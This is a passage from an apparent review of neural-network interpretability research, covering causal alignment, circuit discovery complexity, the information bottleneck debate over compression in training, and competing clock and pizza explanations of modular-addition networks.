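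They then tested whether such maps can be learned, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to determine whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. With linear maps, an algorithm that stores both answers aligned much better with the first two layers than with the third, which could lead a researcher to conclude that the third layer no longer holds the two answers in a usable form. With non-linear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in all three layers, and even a network with random weights reached over 80%.

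The non-linear maps did not succeed with every algorithm. For one that copies the first list, accuracy stayed at about 50%, roughly chance for two possible answers. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted over 99% of its training examples. The map was probably too small to memorise the larger set, so the limit on its size rules out some alignments that exist in theory.

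Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. Only the two largest models ever learned the task, yet the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the map must have supplied what they lacked.

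Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect alignment in the largest model only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that linearity removes much of the freedom, and the parameter count explains why. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store separate answers for thousands of swaps, but a rotation of 1,000 activations has 499,500, so the restriction is weaker in large models unless the analyst tests many swaps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network they were supposed to describe, so they too may have learned part of the task. A linear map will also miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly.

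Testing on new cases is another way to restrict the map. The non-linear maps for language models worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names absent from the map's training data. A map that captured how the model represents word order should have worked for new names too. This test exposes memorisation without assuming linearity, although the analyst still has to decide which new cases are a fair test.

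Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal tests are not enough without an assumption about how networks encode information. They lean towards linear encoding in the language models but admit they cannot justify this formally. Their theorem supports Charles's conjecture where universality could not, because it allows incompatible algorithms to fit one trained network, but only if analysts place no limits on the map between algorithm and network. The proof also requires the algorithm and the network to compute the same function, although a learned map can reach perfect alignment on untrained Pythia models, which do not meet this condition.

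### Does a rock compute everything?

Philosophers had already found a similar problem with physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and the atoms of a rock pass through four arrangements, r₁ to r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer.

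David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's translation covers only what the rock actually did. An object that implements an automaton must also behave correctly in situations that did not arise. If the automaton would have moved from B to C after a different input, the rock must have a state that counts as C and must reach it after that input. Chalmers found this requirement too weak for automata without inputs, because any object with a clock and a dial can meet it. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components, each in a separate part of the object. With 20 two-valued components, there are 1,048,576 combinations, each of which must lead to the right successor, and a rock is very unlikely to satisfy so many conditions.

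The swaps in causal alignment test what would have happened, so they seem to meet Chalmers's first demand. But the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that a free choice of translation can still defeat these tests, at least when the swapped values come from real inputs. Chalmers's second demand is more effective. In a network, it would require each variable to have its own units and prevent the analyst from converting the activations first. This rules out the construction with P and Q, which depends on the conversion. But it can also rule out true explanations, since networks often spread information over many units. In the experiments, alignment without conversion generally had the lowest accuracy.

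There is also less to dispute about a network than about a rock, which has no obvious inputs or outputs. Everyone agrees on what a network receives and returns, so the dispute is only about the steps in between.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Another way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest, such as the circuit with the fewest components that still reproduces a behaviour. But even a small network can have too many possible circuits to check. A network with 50 units has about 10¹⁵ subsets of units, which a computer testing a billion per second could check in 13 days. With 100 units, the same search would take about 40 trillion years.

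Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the circuit discovery problem, no efficient algorithm works on every feedforward network unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false. Finding a circuit that is close to the smallest is also intractable in general.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that the difficulty depends on the type of model. It considers the smallest set of input values that guarantees a model's output whatever the other inputs are. Finding this set is easy for a single unit with a threshold. For example, suppose the unit answers "yes" if 5a + 3b + c is at least 4, and its three binary inputs are all 1. Fixing a = 1 is then enough to guarantee a "yes". In general, an algorithm can rank the inputs by their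 effect and keep the strongest. In a network with hidden layers, no such ranking exists because the effect of one input depends on the others. The problem then belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be even harder than NP-complete problems, because a solver has to find a set and also verify it against every setting of the remaining inputs.

Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts, such as removing components one at a time until the output changes. The circuit that remains can depend on the order of removal. Suppose an output unit fires when at least two of A, B and C are active, and all three are. Removing A first leaves B and C, while removing C first leaves A and B, and both circuits are as small as possible. If the unit needed 10 of 20 active components, there would be 184,756 equally small circuits. Preferring simpler circuits can therefore rule out large ones and still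 leave many explanations.

Shortcuts that test one component at a time can also stop before they reach a minimal circuit. Suppose three components contribute 3, 2 and −2 to an output of 3. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the circuit looks minimal, but removing the last two together leaves the output at 3. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found a similar weakness in criteria proposed for circuits in language models. A circuit could count as faithful, complete and minimal even when a smaller circuit inside it also met all three criteria. Removing components made some incomplete circuits complete.

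Adolfi and colleagues identify more modest goals that are tractable. One is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which contains at least one component whose removal breaks the behaviour. An analyst can put all the components in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably does not, so at some point a single removal must break the behaviour. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million components. The component removed there is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal, but that circuit may still contain many useless components, and another order may lead to a different circuit.

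These proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse than the networks that make the problem hard. Finding the best weights for a network is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually finds good ones. But while engineers can check a trained network on new data, researchers who have found a small circuit usually have no quick way to confirm that no smaller one exists. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. For very small networks, researchers can still search exhaustively and count every circuit that passes.

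## Information theory: when the measuring method decides the result

Researchers who disagree about which algorithm or circuit a network contains might still agree on a measurement. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed measuring how much information a layer holds about the input and about the right answer, which applies to any layer of any network. The dispute that followed was largely about whether anyone can measure this. Charles cited the dispute in 2018, and it has continued into 2026.

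### The information bottleneck

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity takes its values with probabilities pᵢ, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, so four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that knowing T reveals about X. An ordinary trained network computes a layer's activations T from the input X by fixed steps, so X completely determines T, and I(X;T) equals the entropy of T.

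Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise X while keeping what helps to predict a label Y. The best summary T minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where β sets the value of a bit about the label. Suppose X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and Y is its sign. A summary that keeps X whole has I(X;T) = 2 and I(T;Y) = 1. One that keeps only the sign has 1 and 1, and one that keeps only the size has 1 and 0. With β = 2 the three scores are 0, −1 and 1, so the sign is the best of these summaries. It drops a bit that was no use for the prediction.

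Tishby and Zaslavsky treated every layer as a summary of this kind and proposed plotting it as a point, with I(X;T) on one axis and I(T;Y) on the other. During training, each layer traces a path across this information plane. A layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so it cannot hold more information about X or Y than that layer does (the data processing inequality). Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change to T, such as reordering or rescaling the units, so in principle it avoids the problem with sharpness, which depends on the scale of the weights.

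### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed these paths in a small network trained to sort strings of 12 binary digits, of which there are 4,096, into two classes by an artificial rule. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and the hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The researchers trained 50 copies from different random weights, each on a random 85% of the inputs.

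To estimate the information in a layer, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred over all 4,096 inputs. I(T;Y) rose for the first few hundred passes through the training data, and then I(X;T) fell over the next several thousand. Researchers now call these phases fitting and compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Once the training error is low, the differences between batches outweigh the average slope of the loss. The weights then move randomly among settings that fit the data, and they argued that this movement erases irrelevant details of the input.

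They also argued that attempts to interpret single weights or neurons can be meaningless, because a huge number of different networks performed almost optimally. Anyone who accepted this would have little reason to look for circuits.

When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5% of the inputs, the layers lost information about the label during the compression phase. They attributed the overfitting largely to compression, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression prevents overfitting.

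### A unit that only seems to compress

A single unit is enough to show how binning can affect the estimate of I(X;T). The input is again −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The unit multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh or ReLU, and the analyst sorts the output into bins of width 0.2, with one edge at 0. The estimate is the entropy of the binned output.

| Weight | Outputs with tanh | Estimate | Outputs with ReLU | Estimate |
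|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.05, ±0.10 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.76 | 2 bits | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | ±0.995, ±0.99999 | 1 bit | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 1.5 bits |

Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the true value stays at 2 bits throughout training. But if training raises the weight from 0.05 to 3, the tanh estimate rises from 1 bit to 2 and then returns to 1, which looks like fitting followed by compression. The estimate is lower at the start and end because a small weight crowds the outputs together near 0, and a large one crowds them together at the flat ends of the curve. At all three weights, the estimate is 2 bits with bins of width 0.001 and 1 bit with bins of width 1.

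ReLU turns both negative inputs into 0, so the true value here is 1.5 bits. The estimate starts at 0 bits because all four outputs share a bin, then rises to 1.5 and stays there, so no compression appears.

Binning also makes the estimate depend on scale again. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 1 sends the same values to the next layer as one with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, but the estimate is 0 bits for the first and 1.5 bits for the second.

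### The argument over tanh and ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019; conference version 2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues used a similar one-unit model to explain the original result. They reran the 2017 code and saw both phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the range of activations into 100 bins, I(X;T) rose in every ReLU layer and never fell. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

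Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the dispute in *Information Bottleneck*. While the conference was still reviewing the paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and again found no such phases. Morteza Noshad and colleagues later applied their own estimator to ReLU networks and found both.

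Saxe and colleagues argued that a more accurate estimator would not settle the matter. If the input varies continuously and the network has no noise, I(X;T) is generally infinite, because the activations can record the input to unlimited precision. To get a finite value, researchers must assume bins or noise that the network does not use, and different assumptions give different values. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had partly anticipated this in a section of their paper on "the crucial role of noise".

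The critics' other experiments are harder to dismiss as a dispute over estimators, because they compare networks using the same measure. To test whether random wandering of the weights causes compression, they computed each training step from all the data at once, which removes the randomness from the steps. Tanh networks still compressed about as much. The critics also pointed out a gap in the argument, since random wandering makes the weights vary from one training run to the next, but compression concerns how much information one network's activations carry about its input.

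Compression also did not track performance on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs overfitted while they compressed, and a linear network (one without the function f) did well on new data without compressing. In another linear network, 30 inputs mattered for the task and 70 were irrelevant. Information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell during training, but total information about the input did not. A network can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without compression appearing in the information plane.

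Activation functions that flatten out at both ends, like tanh, do not fully explain the compression phase, although a survey, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), attributes it to them rather than to learning itself. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes experiments with estimators that adjust to the activations. Networks with ELU, Swish and a centred version of softplus, none of which flattens out at both ends, also compressed, though less than tanh networks. ReLU networks compressed in some runs but not others.

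### What the bins were measuring

If the true information in these networks could not change, something else must have made the estimates rise and fall. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) identified the cause in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training. This noise was part of the network itself, so I(X;T) was finite and could change. They also built an estimator with a proven limit on its error. Small amounts of noise hardly affected the networks. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

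Their simplest example is a tanh unit with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. As the weight grows, the four outputs first move apart. Then the three outputs from the same class converge, one after another, at the lower end of the curve, where noise makes them impossible to tell apart. The output then carries less information about the input. If the three outputs merged completely, this information would fall from at most 2 bits to 0.81. With more noise, the three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rises as the classes separate. So even when the noise is part of the network, the amount of noise determines whether compression appears.

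The network from 2017 behaved the same way. Information fell when the activations for inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters, and the entropy of the bins rose and fell with the information. The original graphs had therefore recorded a real change in how close together the network's activations lay.

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from reaching the flat ends of tanh. The tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the network that compressed, the loss on new data began to rise after about 3,200 passes. The one-point difference in accuracy is small, but the result shows that the network did not need compression to perform well on this artificial task.

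*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 studies. Six reported compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Comparing these counts would mean little because the studies used different estimators. Geiger explains that estimates from binning, adding noise and the related kernel method all depend on the geometry of a layer's activations. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as widening the bins. With 512 examples in four equal classes, binning gives an estimate of 9 bits if each example has its own bin, 2 bits if each class has one, and 0 if all examples share one bin. He concludes that the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation is less convincing than the evidence against it.

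Shwartz-Ziv himself co-wrote one of the five studies that found no compression, working with Alex Alemi on infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks. His dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes both this study and the 2017 paper. Infinitely wide networks may hardly learn features, as the kernel limit shows, so this result may not carry over to ordinary networks.

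### Networks with a finite number of states

Lorenzen and colleagues looked for a setting that required no estimation. They rounded every activation to one of 256 values during training, so each layer received only the rounded output of the previous one. This made the bins part of the network rather than something added by the analyst. On the 2017 task, they could run all 4,096 inputs and count the resulting states exactly.

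Averaged over 50 runs, the tanh network compressed in its output layer and its last hidden layer, while the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer. Both sides of the dispute were partly right, and the difference between tanh and ReLU was not just an estimation error. Estimation errors did occur when Lorenzen and colleagues applied ordinary binning to unrounded networks. The results changed with the number of bins, and with 30 bins the ReLU estimates even violated the data processing inequality, which the true values must satisfy.

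On the handwritten digits, a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 2 showed small compression phases, but it was only about 90% accurate. Less restricted networks were over 95% accurate, and their hidden layers kept almost all the information about the input throughout training. This is strong evidence against the original explanation, taken literally, because discarding information can't explain why a network does well on new data if the network discards almost none.

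Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, doubt some of these values. Eight units with 256 possible outputs each have 2⁶⁴ joint states, and by their rule a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ examples. With too few examples, nearly every one produces a different state, and the entropy estimate stays near the logarithm of the number of examples. For instance, twenty fair coins have an entropy of 20 bits, but 1,000 throws of all twenty would give an estimate of about 10. The objection applies to the digits, which are a sample of all possible images, but not to the 2017 task, because its 4,096 inputs include every possible input.

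They therefore studied units with only two possible outputs and concentrated on narrow layers, mostly with ten units or fewer. They trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, on the 2017 task, the digits, pictures of clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured compression as the percentage drop in I(X;T) from its highest value to its average over the last 50 passes, so a fall from 8 bits to 6 counts as 25%. Compression was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments. In one digit classifier with an accuracy of 96.8%, a layer ended slightly above 3.3 bits, about what it would need for a single pattern per digit.

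With this measure, however, training need not show two phases. In all the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plot, I(X;T) was highest after the first pass, with no earlier rise. They suggest that ordinary networks show a rise because small initial weights put all the activations into a few bins, as happens to the tanh unit with weight 0.05. A binary unit's output depends only on a sign, so small weights do not have this effect. Binning may therefore also cause part of the initial rise in I(X;T).

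They found no consistent link between compression and performance. In 19 comparisons, each covering one layer of one type of network, more compressed layers went with significantly higher accuracy in 4 cases and significantly lower accuracy in 12. The networks in each comparison differed mainly in the strength of their weight decay. Strong weight decay can make a layer lose information needed for the task, and I(X;T) falls then just as it does when the layer loses irrelevant details. The results cover only small binary networks, but they are among the most reliable measurements so far for such networks.

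### Two phases in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report fitting and compression on a much larger scale, in the pretraining of language models, where a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They measured saved versions of OLMo2, an open family of models, on 10,000 samples of web text. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about both the preceding and the following text rose at first, then information about the preceding text slowly fell as the loss levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but did not compress in the same way. Another model, Pythia 6.9B, was still expanding late in training, which they attribute to too little training data.

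Ordinary binning would take far too much memory for models of this size. Conklin and colleagues used a method called soft entropy instead:

1. Scale each token's activation vector to length 1.
2. Compare its direction with 100 random directions.
3. Divide a total of 1 among the 100 directions, with larger shares for the closer ones.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and take the entropy of the result.

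They repeat the calculation for groups of tokens that share a label, such as the same current token (for X) or the same next token (for Y). Subtracting the groups' average entropy from the overall entropy gives the mutual information.

This method is binning with blurred edges. It measures how widely the vectors' directions spread and ignores their length, so it treats (1, 2) and (10, 20) as identical. With 100 directions, its maximum is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per layer. The highest value that Conklin and colleagues found for single tokens in finished models was 0.15 of this maximum, or about 1 bit. Telling apart even 1,000 equally likely tokens takes about 10 bits. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights and unlimited precision almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. If this remains true during training, the true I(X;T) never changes,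 and the two phases reflect changes in how the vectors are arranged, as they did in the tanh networks.

Conklin and colleagues claim only that their entropy estimate allows comparisons, not that it matches the true entropy. They saw the same two phases with 50 directions instead of 100 and on two other collections of text. These checks are useful, but they vary the settings of a single estimator, whereas the earlier dispute arose when researchers changed the estimator or the activation function. Their work is also a larger step from the original evidence than they suggest. They describe the 2017 networks as trained on MNIST, but those information planes came from small artificial tasks.

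They further conclude that models approach "optimal compression". They treat the line where I(X;T) equals I(T;Y) as the best possible trade-off, although they note that the true limit is generally stricter. Models came closer to the line when the labels were sequences of two, three or four tokens. Part of this may be an artifact of the method, because if every sequence occurred only once in the sample, the two estimates would be equal whatever the model had learned. Single tokens recur far more often, so this objection is weaker for the single-token results, which also show both phases.

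Across 47 finished models, the ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) for single tokens had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, but only 0.07 with how well models follow instructions. A measure of how far the activations separate answers that people prefer from answers they reject had a stronger correlation with the benchmark average, at 0.76. Because the models differ in their data and training methods, these correlations cannot show that compression causes good performance. They do suggest that the estimator measures something useful, regardless of how well it approximates true mutual information.

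### What is left of the original claim

Some networks fit and then compress under some measures, but this is not a general law of training. The claim that random wandering causes the compression fails for the networks where researchers tested it, and the evidence does not support compression as the general reason networks do well on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that trained layers lie close to the theoretical optimum for the bottleneck. That result needs the same caution because it depends on the same 30 bins.

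The clustering result has held up best, and researchers can observe clustering without estimating information. In a convolutional network trained on digits, Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned entropy of whole layers stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training, even with only two bins per unit, so this measure showed almost no change. But when they compared distances between activations, they found that after one pass through the data, images of the same digit were already closer together in the last two layers than images of different digits.

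## Small trained networks with several valid explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of one trained network pass the same test, the kind of evidence Charles's argument lacked. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Since 2023, other teams have proposed several accounts of how networks perform a slightly harder task, modular addition. Some of these accounts disagree because the networks differ, and others because the teams analyzed them differently.

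### Counting explanations of an XOR network

The XOR function takes two binary inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (AND). Another is to check separately for "A without B" and "B without A". Both methods give the correct output for all four input pairs, so we cannot tell from a network's outputs which one it uses, if either.

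Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They then applied two strategies from mechanistic interpretability, each with its own test:

1. Find a circuit and then interpret it. The analyst deletes everything outside the circuit and runs the rest. The circuit is perfect if it still gives the right output every time. The analyst then splits each unit's activations into 0 and 1 at some threshold and labels the unit with a logic gate. The interpretation is valid if the gates and the thresholded activations agree at every step.
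2. Propose an algorithm and then locate it. The analyst writes down a formula for XOR, assigns each intermediate step to one or more units, and tests the assignment with the swaps used in causal alignment. The mapping is perfect if the formula and the network give the same output after every swap.

The first strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the second, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each. Neither strategy singled out an algorithm or a location. These mappings use the network's own units, so this non-identifiability doesn't depend on the arbitrary maps that Sutter and colleagues needed.

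The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

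Training one network on several logic gates at once, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations per gate. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. It probably fell because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare units. Large models have many more units than these networks but also many more tasks, so the XOR results do not predict whether they have more or fewer explanations per behaviour.

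Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and an output. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, so they searched only the part after the first three-unit layer and found 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the complete first part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the problem extends beyond logic gates. However, the part they searched was again tiny, and they counted its circuits without interpreting them.

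### How many of the explanations really differ?

Méloux and colleagues list some of the explanations for another XOR network of the same size, so readers can check how much the explanations differ. An exhaustive search of this network found 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One circuit has 24 interpretations, many of which are nearly the same.

Some of the variety comes from forcing graded activations into two values. One first-layer unit in this circuit roughly tracks how many inputs are 1. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are. The unit computes "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321.

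Other variants differ only in how they treat combinations of unit values that no input produces. For example, if one unit means "not both" and another means "neither", no input can make "neither" true and "not both" false. Two interpretations still count as separate if their next-layer gates differ only in how they treat this combination. Grouping the 24 interpretations by the values they give each unit on the four real inputs leaves six groups. These differ only in where the analyst puts the thresholds, and a description in which the units hold graded counts would cover all of them. Swapping activations between inputs can create the missing combinations, so applying the second strategy's test to the first strategy's results should eliminate some variants.

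The second strategy also found several valid explanations. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four aligned perfectly with this network, through 12 mappings. All four formulas combine OR with AND. Two are the same formula written with different negations, and the other two are longer versions that use OR twice. None of them computes "A without B" and "B without A" separately. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns half of the mappings into the other half, so only six differ by more than their labels. These six differ because two first-layer units both represent OR, and a formula can use either.

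Large totals such as 910,000 are therefore poor estimates of how many algorithms a network supports, and they greatly overstate the evidence that those algorithms are fundamentally different. In a broader set of small networks trained without noise in the inputs, an average of 2.7 formulas aligned with each network, through about ten mappings. The finding of non-identifiability still holds, because "not both" and "neither" are incompatible claims about what a unit stores and both pass the test. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so the effect does not depend on training. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a good explanation has to be unique.

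### Modular addition with angles

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. It suits this kind of research because the list of inputs is finite and the mathematics is well understood. Networks that learn it often show "grokking", which means they fit the training examples early but start to get new ones right only much later.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that it turns addition into rotation. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The network's embedding (its table of stored values for each input) represents a number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), which is the tip of a clock hand at the angle wa. The network then adds the two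 angles with the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, or logit, equal to cos w(a + b − c). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). Applying the identities to these values gives (0.87, 0.5), which is the position of 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, so the right answer leads by only 0.13. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the lead. Each hour is then 150°, and the two neighbours score −0.87. When the network adds the scores for both frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, get 1.

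Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies in their network. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss significantly worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. These ablations are strong evidence that the formula describes the outputs, but weaker evidence about how the network computes them, because more than one procedure can produce such scores.

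### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the clock and described an alternative. The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with its attention step. The paper compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so it could only add the two points.

The alternative, the pizza, takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The resulting score is

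|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums give 1. For 10 + 4, the points lie opposite each other and the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores 0. Networks can make up for this by using several frequencies, since points that are opposite at one frequency may not be opposite at another.

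In a pizza network, the score for the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues measured this with "distance irrelevance", which is close to 1 if the difference doesn't affect the score. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with standard attention. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings. It should be 1 for a pizza network, and it was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with standard attention.

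They then trained many networks whose attention lay between constant and standard. At a certain strength of attention, which was higher in wider networks, the measures switched sharply from indicating pizza to indicating clock. They applied the same measures throughout and changed only the networks' design, so the experiment shows that the networks themselves differed. But the two algorithms do not cover every case, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained.

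Their data also show how easily a researcher could have missed the pizza. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single frequency, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested how well the wrong formula can fit, using artificial scores that followed the pizza formula exactly. Clock-type waves explained 81% of the variance in these scores, and pizza-type waves did equally well on artificial clock scores. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher also fits the other. Adding pizza terms to clock terms explained another 19% of the variance in the artificial pizza scores, but at most another 0.12% in the networks that Sager and colleagues had trained.

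### Do clocks exist?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. They start from the finding that, before ReLU, a first-layer unit receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ are phases that the unit learns. If the phases are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

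All the units with this frequency then depend on the same two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the units instead receive four separate numbers, which form a torus (the surface of a ring). Neither the two sums nor the four numbers form the circle that the clock algorithm produces.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, a clock and a pizza. In both, for the frequency they examined, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, and the points formed the same disc, so the supposed clock had the pizza's geometry. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

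This experiment is good evidence against the clock as a description of the first hidden layer, but the data don't fully support the claim that both designs run the same algorithm. In the networks with standard attention, a few units also carried a term in a + b, which is expected under the clock but not under the simple formula for a unit. The researchers conclude that the two designs are very close under all metrics, yet in their statistical table they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity as "very strong". Zhong and colleagues were right that attention changes how networks behave, but probably wrong that standard attention produces a pure clock.

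Distance irrelevance can rule out a pizza, but a high value doesn't show that a network multiplies as a clock does. Fully connected networks that receive the two numbers separately score high on this measure, yet Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the first layers of these networks form a torus. Sager and colleagues found values above 0.97 in networks of this type, so their result doesn't show which intermediate steps the networks use.

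### Representations or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five items, called S₅, where combining means doing one rearrangement after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

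1. Convert a and b to their matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix of ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The trace in step 3 is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the formula of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

In a network trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found the standard and sign representations. The standard trace is the number of items left in place, minus 1. If a candidate answer c is right, undoing it leaves all five items in place, for a score of 4. If c differs from the right answer by one swap, three items stay in place and the score is 2. The sign trace is 1 if the number of swaps is even and −1 if it is odd. Adding the two traces raises the right answer's score to 5, while the highest score for a wrong answer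 stays at 2. Together, the two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores.

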